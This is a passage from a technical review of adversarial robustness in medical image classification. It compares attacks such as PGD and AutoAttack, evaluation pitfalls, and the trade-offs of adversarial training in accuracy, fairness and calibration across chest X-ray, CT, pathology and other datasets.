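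Dong and colleagues used 10,000 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and trained a ResNet-18 to recognise 14 diseases. They measured AUROC, for which a constant answer scores 0.5. PGD at 1/255 reduced the undefended network's AUROC from 0.710 to 0.233. With standard adversarial training at 8/255, the network scored 0.714 on unaltered images, 0.671 at 1/255, 0.626 at 2/255, 0.531 at 4/255 and 0.355 at 8/255. It remained useful at 2/255, was close to guessing at 4/255, and ranked diseased patients below healthy ones more often than not at 8/255.

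Labels are scarce in many medical collections, and Li, Pan and Zhu, who had warned that this limits robustness, train on unlabelled scans too. A network first assigns each unlabelled scan a provisional diagnosis, called a pseudo-label, and adversarial training then uses both the labelled and the pseudo-labelled scans. If the first network misreads a type of scan, the adversarially trained network learns to make the same mistake robustly. Li, Pan and Zhu also add a detector that models the network's internal features on unaltered scans and rejects any scan whose features fall far outside that pattern. The survey by Dong and colleagues records tests on retinal cross-sections with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but not with AutoAttack. It also describes work on small medical datasets in which self-supervised pre-training, which learns from unlabelled images, gave better robustness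 and better performance on unaltered images than transfer from a network trained on another task.

In 2022, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared convolutional networks on pathology slides with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The two performed about equally well on unaltered slides, but transformers were far more robust to attack without any adversarial training. Adversarial training helped convolutional networks mainly when the defenders knew which attack to expect. The advantage of transformers has not held generally. Most large pathology models are now transformers, and Wang's 2026 attack fooled one of them on most tissue patches, though with a large budget. A transformer in a 2025 study of skin photographs also needed adversarial training to recover.

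### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that adversarial training works on medical images. It tests networks with AutoAttack at 4/255 on five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of biomedical images shrunk to the same small size. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a classifier that always predicts the same class scores 100% divided by the number of classes, however common that class is.

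| Images | Constant answer | Unaltered, adversarial training | AutoAttack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | 11% | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-ray (PneumoniaMNIST) | 50% | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal cross-sections (OctMNIST) | 25% | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Abdominal CT (OrganSMNIST) | 9% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST) | 50% | 74.8% | 64.8% |

Under attack, the undefended networks scored 0% on all five sets. The defended networks did much better on each set than a classifier that always gives the same answer, even in the two-class tasks, where the margins were 24 and 15 points. These results are much stronger than Dong's at the same budget. The small images may explain part of the difference, because an attacker who can change each pixel by only a few levels does more damage when there are more pixels, and a full-size hospital scan has far more.

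None of the five sets contains skin photographs. A search found no AutoAttack test of an adversarially trained skin classifier from 2025 or 2026, so Dong's 2024 figures remain the strictest available. Newer skin studies report much higher numbers. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), adversarial training raised a vision transformer's accuracy on altered images to 90.0%. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* found the best balance when adversarial training was combined with a step that cleans each image before classification. Dong's skin classifiers scored at most 69.6% even on unaltered photographs, so the 90.0% more likely reflects a different task or a weaker attack than a real advance in robustness.

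Adversarial training has also been applied to foundation models, large networks that developers pre-train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applied it to vision-language models, which answer written questions about medical images. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' accuracy fell to about 25% under PGD. Adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack to about 84%. Versions that wrote out their reasoning before answering did better under attack than versions that answered directly, but the direct versions did better on unaltered images.

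Robustness gains on one collection may not carry over to another. Dong and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a radiology version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a large set of chest X-rays and reports, then tested it on three other X-ray collections without further training. With the best of three fine-tuning methods, a 20-step PGD attack lowered AUROC from 0.866 to 0.694 on CheXpert, from 0.702 to 0.541 on ChestX-ray14, and from 0.627 to 0.505 on PadChest, which covers 192 diseases. Under attack, the model was barely better than chance on ChestX-ray14 and no better than chance on PadChest, so the team's conclusion that the robustness generalises effectively is fair only for CheXpert.

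Testing models that answer in words is also difficult because software must determine whether each answer gives the right diagnosis. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) scores the verdict stated in each answer instead of searching for keywords, since a wrong answer can still mention the right word. Its main attack tests use 128 images from each of two classes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%.

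### How a robustness figure misleads

Weak attacks make defences look stronger than they are, as Dong's results clearly show. On the four retinal grades, FGSM left the undefended ResNet-18 with 9.2% accuracy at 4/255 and 20.4% at 8/255. The strongest possible attack does at least as much damage with a larger budget, so FGSM must have taken too long a step. Defended networks show the same effect on a smaller scale. On the same task at 8/255, HAT's ResNet-18 kept 11.3% accuracy under PGD and 1.7% under AutoAttack.

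AutoAttack is slow, but still fast enough that a final test should include it. In Dong's timings for the retinal images, FGSM took 0.6 seconds, PGD 23 seconds and AutoAttack 739 seconds, about 12 minutes. Yet only five of the roughly 70 medical defence studies listed in the survey include AutoAttack results, and only one of those five adversarially trained a classifier.

AutoAttack also has a gap that matters for diagnosis. One of its PGD attacks uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio, where "logits" are the raw class scores z. In its basic form it is

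$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. Very large scores can push the cross-entropy gradient to zero, which hides it from an attack. Dividing by the gap between these two scores avoids this problem. But a classifier with two diagnoses has no third-highest score, and the targeted version of the loss that AutoAttack runs also needs a fourth. A team testing a two-class or three-class classifier must therefore replace this loss or rely on the other attacks, and should state which it did.

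*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work that found the changes AutoAttack makes to images easy to detect and its results sensitive to image resolution. The paper also compares AutoAttack with a simpler protocol of FGSM and PGD, and the two lead to similar overall conclusions for nearly all the training methods and network designs tested. AutoAttack is a sensible minimum test for a defence that consists of a single trained network, but it does not replace an attack designed for a particular defence.

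An adaptive attack takes every part of the defence into account. If a defence cleans the image before classification, for example, the attacker should compute gradients through the cleaning step. Athalye's team broke most of the defences it studied in 2018 by adapting its attacks in this way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* follows a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which recommends adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and a check that each attack has converged, meaning that more steps would no longer help.

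A robustness score can mislead if the attack budget is too large or too small. A budget of 8/255 is three times the largest that Bortsova's team judged subtle. A radiologist might notice noise of that size, especially against the plain dark background of an X-ray, so a poor score at 8/255 may understate protection against attacks too subtle to notice. A high score at a budget of a fraction of a brightness level shows protection against only tiny changes. Reporting scores at several budgets, as Dong's team did, lets readers find the relevant one.

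Asking clinicians is the most direct way to decide which budget is relevant. For *When Background Matters* (2026), three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated attacks on a five-point scale. An attack could earn the top score only if its changes were imperceptible and the resulting text was clinically harmful. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* notes that sticker-like patches are often obvious because they disrupt the image's appearance. Limits on how much each pixel can change don't measure this kind of visibility.

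Chest X-rays pose a separate problem because one patient can have several diseases at once. Xu and colleagues show an X-ray on which a classifier correctly found effusion (fluid around the lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), with probabilities of 95%, 97% and 73%. An attack at 4/255 cut all three below 3% and raised hernia to 92% and mass to 98%. Across the test set, the attack also produced links between predicted diseases that were absent from the original predictions.

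When a classifier checks each scan for 14 diseases, robust accuracy can hide or exaggerate the harm an attack does. If an attack reverses one of 14 correct answers, accuracy averaged over diseases is still 93%, though that answer may be the one that matters. A classifier that always answers "absent" also scores well on this measure, because most patients lack most of the 14 diseases. Xu's 81.6% for a chest X-ray classifier after standard adversarial training is therefore hard to interpret. Counting a scan as correct only when all 14 answers are right can exaggerate the harm, because a harmless change in one minor finding then counts as a failure.

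Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, compared seven models on three datasets and found that assessments of robustness depended on the dataset, the network design and the robustness measure. They argue that earlier studies ignored how diseases occur together, how often experts disagree about labels, and how much harm each successful attack would cause. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion would also keep to combinations of diseases that doctors often see, whereas most tests allow a wider range of attacks.

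### A hybrid ensemble that appears to beat adversarial training

These checks change the meaning of a recent result. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Chahid, Chahid and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC under PGD of 0.919 for a hybrid ensemble and 0.700 for standard adversarial training. The ensemble combines a small convolutional network with a random forest, a vote among 200 decision trees. The forest uses statistics of the whole image, such as the skew of its brightness values, its roughness and how its detail is spread across fine and coarse patterns. The final score weights the network at 0.4 and the forest at 0.6.

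The team's algorithm outputs either "clean" or "adversarial", so the ensemble's AUROC of 0.919 measures how well it recognises altered X-rays, not how well it diagnoses patients. Consistent with this, the AUROC rose from 0.863 at ε = 0.003 (0.8/255) to 0.919 at ε = 0.006 (1.5/255). Larger alterations are easier to detect, whereas a diagnostic classifier's accuracy against the best attack cannot rise as ε grows.

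The comparison with adversarial training is unfair because adversarial training teaches a network to give a scan and its altered copy the same diagnosis, while a detector has to tell them apart. A network that perfectly ignored the alterations would be no better than chance as a detector, with an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC of 0.700 therefore does not measure how well adversarial training protects a diagnosis.

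Even as a detector, the ensemble was tested only weakly, because Chahid and colleagues assume an attacker who has the network's gradients but knows nothing about the forest, which has most of the weight in the ensemble. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks are possible and leave for future work whether an attacker could shape the noise to preserve the image statistics. The ensemble also adds little at the larger budget, where the convolutional network alone reached 0.901.

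Detectors also have to work when attacks are rare, but the team's data contained equal numbers of clean and altered images. If one scan in 10,000 were altered and a detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean scans, a hospital would investigate about 500 false alarms for every altered scan. The team reports 108 false positives for the ensemble and 138 for the network alone, and stresses the burden that false alarms place on radiologists.

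A fair comparison would have a diagnostic classifier protected by the detector and an adversarially trained classifier diagnose the same scans. It would count how many altered scans led to a wrong diagnosis without a warning and how many clean scans were flagged. The attacker would target the classifier and both parts of the detector together. Square Attack could do this even though the forest's decision trees have no useful gradients, because it doesn't need them.

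## What adversarial training does to diagnostic accuracy

Most scans that a hospital's classifier reads will be unaltered, so if adversarial training lowers accuracy on them, the loss affects patients even if no attack ever occurs. In Dong's retinal benchmark, accuracy on unaltered scans fell from 71.3% to 58.8%, but several other medical studies report no loss. The loss depends on the evidence the network relied on before adversarial training, the perturbation budget, the number of training scans and the training method.

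### A clear sign and 101 faint cues

Suppose a classifier looks for a collapsed lung, and each X-ray offers two kinds of evidence. One is a clear sign, the visible edge of the lung, which gives the right answer on 80% of scans. The other is a set of 101 independent, faint texture cues, each of which gives the right answer on only 60% of scans. A majority vote of the cues is right whenever at least 51 of them are right, which happens with probability

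$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98$$

The vote alone is 97.9% accurate, 18 percentage points more than the clear sign alone. Adding the clear sign to the vote with the best possible weight raises accuracy only to 98.4%, so ordinary training gains little from using it.

If each faint cue depends on a brightness difference of only a level or two, an attacker can reverse all 101 with a small perturbation. The vote is then right only on the scans it used to get wrong, about 2% of the total. The lung edge differs from its surroundings by many more levels, so the same attack cannot reverse it, and a network that relies on the edge alone scores 80% with or without an attacker. Adversarial training favours the edge-only network because it minimises the loss on altered images, and clean accuracy falls from 98% to 80%.

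In this example, the robust network has higher average accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 19% of all scans, which few hospitals would expect. Otherwise, it is the better choice only if attacked scans matter more than others, for instance because the attacker picks the patients and the direction of the error.

The example simplifies a construction by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They consider one feature that matches the label with probability p and many others that are each only weakly related to it. They prove that if an attacker can reverse the weak features, then for any classifier

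$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error rate}$$

With p = 0.8, the multiplier is 4. A classifier with 98% clean accuracy can have at most 8% robust accuracy, and one with 90% can have at most 40%. No classifier can score above 80% on both. This limit comes from the evidence in the images, so collecting more scans does not relax it.

Real cues are not independent, because many textures in a scan come from the same tissue, scanner or image processing. A vote among them therefore improves accuracy less than the example suggests, and giving them up would also reduce accuracy less.

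### Fragile patterns in biomedical images

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues tested whether medical networks learn non-robust patterns. A pattern is non-robust if it helps predict the diagnosis but a tiny adversarial change makes it point to a different one. Their test isolates these patterns in four steps.

1. They trained an ordinary network on each of five MedMNIST collections.
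2. For every training image that the network classified correctly, they picked a class at random and ran 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 until the network returned that class.
3. They relabelled the altered image with the randomly chosen class and trained a new network on these images alone.
4. They tested the new network on untouched images with their true diagnoses.

To a specialist, the new training set looks like the original scans with random labels. Only the fragile patterns that PGD switched match the labels, so a network trained on this set that still learns to diagnose real images must have learned from those patterns.

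The new networks scored well above chance on all five datasets. Balanced accuracy was 59.2% on colon tissue, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% for pneumonia on chest X-rays, where chance is 50%. An adversarially trained network scored 83.7% on the same unaltered X-rays, so for this task, patterns that no radiologist would recognise were almost as informative as the robust ones.

Training with TRADES at 4/255, which discourages the use of fragile patterns, lowered balanced accuracy by 2 to 12 points across the five collections. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on colon tissue and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal cross-sections. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 lowered it slightly further. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, too small to show many of the fine diagnostic signs that radiologists use, so the loss on full-size scans could be quite different.

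### Whether the loss is unavoidable

The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues applies when the robust evidence is imperfect and the remaining information is in features that an attacker can reverse. It does not establish how common such tasks are. A change of 2/255 per pixel rarely affects a radiologist's reading, so a classifier that used the same evidence could in principle match the radiologist's accuracy and also be robust. The unavoidable loss is the accuracy a network gains from patterns that people cannot see and attackers can reverse. This loss may be very small for diagnoses where networks do no better than specialists.

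Some of the measured loss also comes from the training method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports 94.2% clean and 48.3% robust accuracy, against 87.3% and 45.8% for Mądry's PGD-trained network. Its method trains on a mix of unaltered images and images altered at several budgets. The two robust accuracies may come from attacks of different strength, but the clean accuracy is only about a point below that of ordinary training. Giving unaltered images more weight raised the network's clean accuracy to 94.6% but lowered its robust accuracy to 46.6%. The same change improved both accuracies in a smaller ResNet-18.

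Studies disagree about how the amount of training data changes the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. Medical results mostly show the opposite, with the largest losses on small datasets. Two effects probably compete. Altered images act as extra training data, which helps a network that has too few examples if the changes are ones it should ignore, but a robust rule also takes more examples to learn than an ordinary one. The benefit for small training sets was weaker on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet than on MNIST, so a hospital with a few thousand scans should not count on it.

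### Separate normalisation for clean and altered scans

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues tried to remove the loss of accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. For the training attack, they used ten-step PGD at ε = 0.005, or about 1.3/255.

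Han's team changed batch normalisation, which rescales values using their average and spread. Unaltered and adversarial images produce different averages and spreads, so a single set of normalisation settings is a compromise between them. The team gave the network two sets, one for each kind of image, and shared all the other parameters. Each update adds the loss on unaltered images to the loss on adversarial images, each computed with the matching settings.

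With a single set of batch normalization layers, adversarial training clearly lowered AUROC on the knee and lung images, and lowered it less on the much larger chest X-ray collection. With two sets, there was no significant difference from ordinary training in AUROC, sensitivity or specificity. A comparison of the networks' layers suggests why. With a single set, roughly the first 35 layers, about 65% of the network, carried nearly the same information, as if the network had become much shallower. With two sets, the layers stayed distinct for unaltered scans.

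The claim of equal accuracy needs some caution because Han's team counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001, and the internal chest X-ray test set had only 202 scans. A loss of several points could have been judged not significant. The external test, on 22,433 X-rays from another institution, is stronger evidence. There, the network with two sets came close to the ordinary one but did slightly worse on cardiomegaly, edema (fluid in the lungs) and atelectasis. For pneumonia, the adversarially trained networks were both less accurate and less stable on the CheXpert test. The team suggests this was because only 2.4% of CheXpert images are positive for pneumonia.

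The network was as accurate as one trained ordinarily when it processed unaltered scans with the clean settings, and it was robust when it processed altered scans with the adversarial settings. A hospital does not know which scans an attacker has altered, so it cannot choose the settings to match. Using the clean settings for every scan may lose much of the protection, and using the adversarial settings may lose the accuracy. Han's results show that a network can train on adversarial examples without harming diagnosis, but a hospital would need to measure clean and robust accuracy with the same settings before relying on both.

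### What radiologists made of the saliency maps

The clearest benefit in Han's study was to the saliency maps used to explain the network's output. These maps show how strongly each pixel affects the network's loss, usually as coloured spots over the scan. Six radiologists independently rated the maps for 100 images of each type, from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points to it clearly and unambiguously). The table gives the mean scores.

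| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set of normalisation settings | Adversarial, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The radiologists found the ordinary network's maps almost useless. Adversarial training improved the maps on every type of image, but the best average rating was still between 2 (a doubtful, moderate correlation) and 3 (a definite but partial one). Extra training images alone do not explain the improvement. When one radiologist rated 100 chest X-rays, maps from networks trained with random pixel noise scored 1.14 and 1.35, while those from the adversarially trained network scored 2.14.

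According to Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training forces a network to ignore shifts of a level or two in every pixel, which would not change a person's diagnosis. The network then has to rely on larger structures, so its gradients highlight structures that a person would recognise. In a kidney CT example from Mouton's study, the robust network's map stayed on the relevant anatomy after an attack, while the ordinary network's map looked like noise and changed markedly.

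Doctors may not make better decisions with a map, even if it highlights the right place. Han's team calls this an open question, and the radiologists in its study rated the maps without using them to diagnose patients.

### A separate margin for each scan

Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every scan, including scans close to the boundary between two diagnoses. Perturbing such a scan by the full budget can mean its label no longer fits. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) instead gives each training scan its own budget.

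Each scan's perturbation budget starts small and grows by a fixed step after every epoch in which PGD fails to change the diagnosis. Once PGD succeeds, the software finds the point where the diagnosis switches and cuts the budget to the average of its old value and the distance to that point. The network trains on both unaltered scans and altered scans placed at the boundary. The aim is for boundaries to settle about midway between scans of different classes.

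The IMA team trained on 2,022 CT images from São Paulo hospitals and tested on 400 more, 200 from infected patients and 200 from uninfected ones. They measured the perturbation by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a distance of 5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 greyscale image changes each pixel by about 5.7/255. The table shows accuracy for some of the methods tested.

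| Training | Unaltered | Distance 1 | Distance 5 | Distance 10 | Distance 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.75% | 9.98% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IMA | 91.25% | 90.25% | 83.25% | 57.00% | 0.0% |
| PGD, distance 10 | 93.50% | 92.25% | 83.50% | 53.50% | 0.0% |
| PGD, distance 20 | 95.25% | 25.50% | 21.50% | 22.50% | 3.00% |
| TRADES | 97.25% | 12.75% | 11.00% | 19.75% | 48.75% |

Compared with the ordinary network, IMA misdiagnosed 18 more of the 400 unaltered images, and plain PGD training at distance 10 misdiagnosed 9 more. The two methods were about equally robust, so on this task IMA had no clear advantage over plain PGD training with a well-chosen budget. IMA is still useful in practice because its margin estimates indicate what that budget should be, which otherwise takes repeated trial runs to find.

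TRADES and PGD training at distance 20 kept the most accuracy on unaltered images, but both failed under even the smallest attack. TRADES was also more accurate under attack at distance 30 than at distance 1, which could not happen if the attacks were the strongest possible. Those runs probably went wrong. They illustrate why a team that reports no loss of accuracy on unaltered images must also show that the network became robust.

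### Augmentation and a CT quality checker

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined adversarial training with ordinary augmentation. Their loss consists of the cross-entropy on the PGD-altered scan and a penalty when the network's probabilities differ between the original scan, an augmented copy and the PGD-altered copy. They trained on mammograms, and on chest X-rays and lung ultrasound frames that were both classified as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal.

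The combined method kept its accuracy on unaltered X-rays and mammograms, but both it and standard adversarial training lost some on unaltered ultrasound images. The ultrasound set had 3,119 frames from only 195 videos. If frames from the same video appeared in both the training and test sets, all the accuracies on that set are too high, and the comparison is weaker evidence of how the methods would perform on new patients.

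In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (June 2026), Balli, Stendardo and colleagues found that adversarial training made a model observer much more robust, with no measurable loss of accuracy. A model observer is a program that stands in for human readers when technicians choose a CT scanner's settings. It rates, from 0 to 3, how confident a person would be that an image contains an object, and marks where the object is. The team used 30,000 CT images of a phantom, a plastic block with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 mm wide, rather than images of patients.

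Before adversarial training, a Carlini–Wagner attack changed the confidence score in 52% of cases. This fell to 7% when training included altered images aimed at the score, and to 13% when training also covered the location. The area under the localisation curve, which combines detecting an insert with placing it correctly, did not change significantly. The team first tried retraining on stored altered images, which did not help. Training worked only when the altered images were computed afresh during training, as in standard adversarial training.

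The 7% figure probably overstates the protection. The Carlini–Wagner attack sets no limit on the size of the change, so a working version should eventually fool almost any undefended network. This one succeeded only 52% of the time, which suggests that it often failed to find changes that existed. A one-step attack on the defended network had almost no effect up to ε = 0.01 (2.6/255) but succeeded about 60% of the time at ε = 0.1 (about 26/255).

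The lack of any loss of accuracy fits the example of the clear sign. An insert in a uniform plastic block is a simple object with few competing textures, so the network can do the task with robust evidence alone. The evidence for a tumour in living tissue is rarely as clear.

### Why some studies find a cost and others do not

The table compares the results for patients' images. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues gave their perturbation budgets as single numbers. The conversion here assumes these are Euclidean distances spread evenly over greyscale pixels from 0 to 1. The budgets for the COVID-19 CT images are converted the same way.

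| Images | Training images | Training budget per pixel | Effect on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue (Mouton) | 89,996 | 4/255 | Balanced accuracy 88.6% to 76.1% |
| Chest X-ray (Han) | 191,027 | 1.3/255 | Small loss of AUROC with one set of normalisation settings, none significant with two |
| Knee MRI (Han) | about 2,500 | 1.3/255 | Clear loss with one set, none significant with two |
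| COVID-19 CT, plain PGD (IMA study) | 2,022 | about 11/255 | Accuracy 95.75% to 93.50% |
| Chest X-ray (Martínez-Martínez) | about 5,100 | about 2.3/255 | No loss |
| Mammogram (Martínez-Martínez) | about 7,300 | about 0.04/255 | No loss |
| Lung ultrasound (Martínez-Martínez) | about 2,500 | about 0.3/255 | Some loss |

Studies that find no loss of accuracy mostly train with small perturbation budgets. The mammogram study's budget is so small that its result is almost no evidence of how much accuracy a classifier would lose by learning to resist a realistic attack. Budget size does not fully explain the differences, however, because ultrasound classifiers lost accuracy at a smaller budget than chest X-ray classifiers that lost none. The number of training images does not fully explain them either, since accuracy fell by more than 12 points on the colon tissue set, which had about 90,000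 images.

The effect on accuracy probably depends most on the task. Colon tissue classes differ in fine texture, which an attacker can alter within a few brightness levels, while an enlarged heart or a large patch of pneumonia changes shape or density over thousands of pixels. This is an inference from a handful of studies that also differ in network, resolution and training recipe, and a fair test would vary one of these at a time.

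The measured effect of adversarial training also depends on the metric. AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, so it can stay the same when all the scores shift. Accuracy and sensitivity depend on a threshold, and one chosen for the original network may work poorly for the adversarially trained one. Han's team chose a threshold for each network, as any hospital replacing its classifier should.

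*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* reports that adversarial training cut successful evasion attacks by 58% but lowered accuracy on clean inputs. It attributes the drop to overfitting on adversarial patterns rather than to the loss of useful but fragile ones. If that is right, early stopping and more data should recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Missed disease and false alarms

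To see what a few points of accuracy mean for patients, suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people for a disease that 2.4% of them have, the share of CheXpert images labelled positive for pneumonia. That gives 240 diseased patients and 9,760 healthy ones. The accuracies in the table come from the COVID-19 CT test, which had equal numbers of infected and uninfected images, so each accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The IMA paper's table does not report the two separately, so the first three rows here assume they are equal, and the next two show the extremes possible at IMA's 91.25% accuracy.

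| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed patients | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Accuracy in this population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.75% | 95.75% | 10 | 415 | 36% | 95.8% |
| PGD training | 93.50% | 93.50% | 16 | 634 | 26% | 93.5% |
| IMA, errors split evenly | 91.25% | 91.25% | 21 | 854 | 20% | 91.3% |
| IMA, whole loss in sensitivity | 86.75% | 95.75% | 32 | 415 | 33% | 95.5% |
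| IMA, whole loss in specificity | 95.75% | 86.75% | 10 | 1,293 | 15% | 87.0% |
| Always answers "healthy" | 0% | 100% | 240 | 0 | – | 97.6% |

If the loss is split evenly between sensitivity and specificity, a drop of 4.5 points doubles both the missed patients and the false alarms. If it falls entirely on sensitivity, the classifier misses three times as many patients, but its accuracy in this population hardly changes (95.5% against 95.8%), so a hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would not notice. A classifier that labeled everyone disease-free would have even higher accuracy in this population.

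Adversarial training can also change which errors an attack causes. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* found that retraining did not affect accuracy on unaltered test images. For chest X-rays, it reduced the attack's success rate from 81.7% to 46.7%. But the retrained network labelled most of the attacked X-rays normal, so the remaining errors were mostly missed disease. Whether that is better depends on whom the attacker wants to harm, since missed diagnoses would help an insurer avoid paying for treatment.

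### Diseases and patient groups

Average accuracy can hide a loss that falls mainly on some diseases. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produces large gaps between classes in clean and robust accuracy, while ordinary training does not. The adversarially trained networks lose accuracy on the difficult classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes under many setups, which adversarial training seems to widen. It attributes the gaps partly to classes having similar features. *GF-Score* (2026) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy differed by more than 30 points between classes.

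These studies used everyday photographs. The nearest medical parallel is the pneumonia result in Han's study, where accuracy fell for a disease that is rare and easily confused with other causes of cloudy lungs. A hospital should therefore compare sensitivity before and after adversarial training for each disease separately.

Training can be changed to treat classes more evenly, but studies disagree on whether this worsens overall performance. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, raising the weight of weaker classes in the loss lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, train on the mix of classes that the network handles worst, and report that two epochs of fine-tuning can make an unfair robust network fair without lowering its overall clean or robust accuracy. In a medical collection with a few dozen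 cases of the rarest disease, the worst class may be worst by chance, so the method could fit noise.

A search found no study that measures how adversarial training changes gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups of patients, but ordinary classifiers already have such gaps. *CheXclusion* (2020) examined networks trained on three large chest X-ray collections for differences by sex, age, race and insurance type in sensitivity, the share of sick people who are correctly diagnosed. A group's sensitivity can be well below average even if overall accuracy is high. For most combinations of collection and patient attribute, the size of the gap was not significantly related to the group's share of the cases, so collecting more scans from a neglected group may not close it.

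The clear-sign example suggests how adversarial training might create an accuracy gap between patient groups. Suppose the lung edge gives the right answer on 90% of scans in one group and 70% in another of equal size, perhaps because the second group includes more people too ill to stand for a good X-ray. The faint cues work equally well in both. An ordinary network that relies on the cues is about 98% accurate in each group, while a robust network that relies on the edge is 90% accurate in the first and 70% in the second. Average accuracy falls to 80%, as in the original example, but the groups now differ by 20 points.

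Whether this happens in practice needs direct measurement. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found that how strongly classifiers built on a large chest X-ray model encoded attributes such as race did not predict unequal performance. The network's early layers encoded race most weakly yet produced the largest performance gaps. Even if adversarial training makes a classifier discard subtle patterns linked to race, a team therefore cannot conclude that the classifier treats groups equally.

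### Whether the probabilities remain reliable

Doctors may use a classifier's probability as well as its diagnosis. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the scans it scores at 0.8 come from patients with the disease. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), so a lower score is better.

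On chest X-rays, the combined method was the only one that kept a low Brier score on both unaltered and high-contrast images while remaining strongly robust to attack. The Brier scores of standard adversarial training and ordinary training were both sensitive to the change in contrast. On mammograms, the combined method had a better Brier score on unaltered images than the other methods that trained for contrast changes and attacks together, and only plain contrast augmentation beat it on high-contrast images. On ultrasound, it did worse than two competing methods when contrast changed.

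The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to separate sick from healthy patients. At a prevalence of 2.4%, a program that gives every patient a probability of 0.024 is perfectly calibrated on average and has an excellent Brier score of 0.023, but it cannot separate sick patients from healthy ones. The study is evidence that adversarial training does not by itself make probabilities reliable on images from a different source, but it does not settle how the training affects calibration on unaltered scans.

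### Blur, brightness and other ordinary faults

Blurred, noisy or badly exposed images are far more common in hospitals than attacks. *RoMIA*, a framework for making chest X-ray models more robust, cites studies in which accuracy fell when noise was added, when X-rays were photographed with a smartphone, and when the images came from a different hospital. If adversarial training protects against such problems, this could offset the accuracy lost on good images.

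Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier still gives the right answer when an image changes at random within a stated range. This measure averages over the likely changes, whereas robust accuracy considers only the worst one. On the colon tissue images, a ResNet-18 with 90.7% clean accuracy scored 66.0% under defocus, 40.2% under motion blur and 77.0% under changes of colour saturation. A ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images but no better on saturation and barely better on motion blur, at 40.7%. The team did not test adversarially trained networks, so the results show how much room there is for improvement but not whether adversarial training provides it.

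Mouton's study does test this, by applying contrast changes, noise, blur, compression and other faults to the same five collections. Adversarial training raised average balanced accuracy on the degraded images for every collection except the pneumonia X-rays. It rose from 24.9% to 45.8% for colon tissue and from 27.7% to 60.9% for retinal cross-sections. The ordinary networks had not trained on degraded images, and doing so might have closed part of the gap with less computation.

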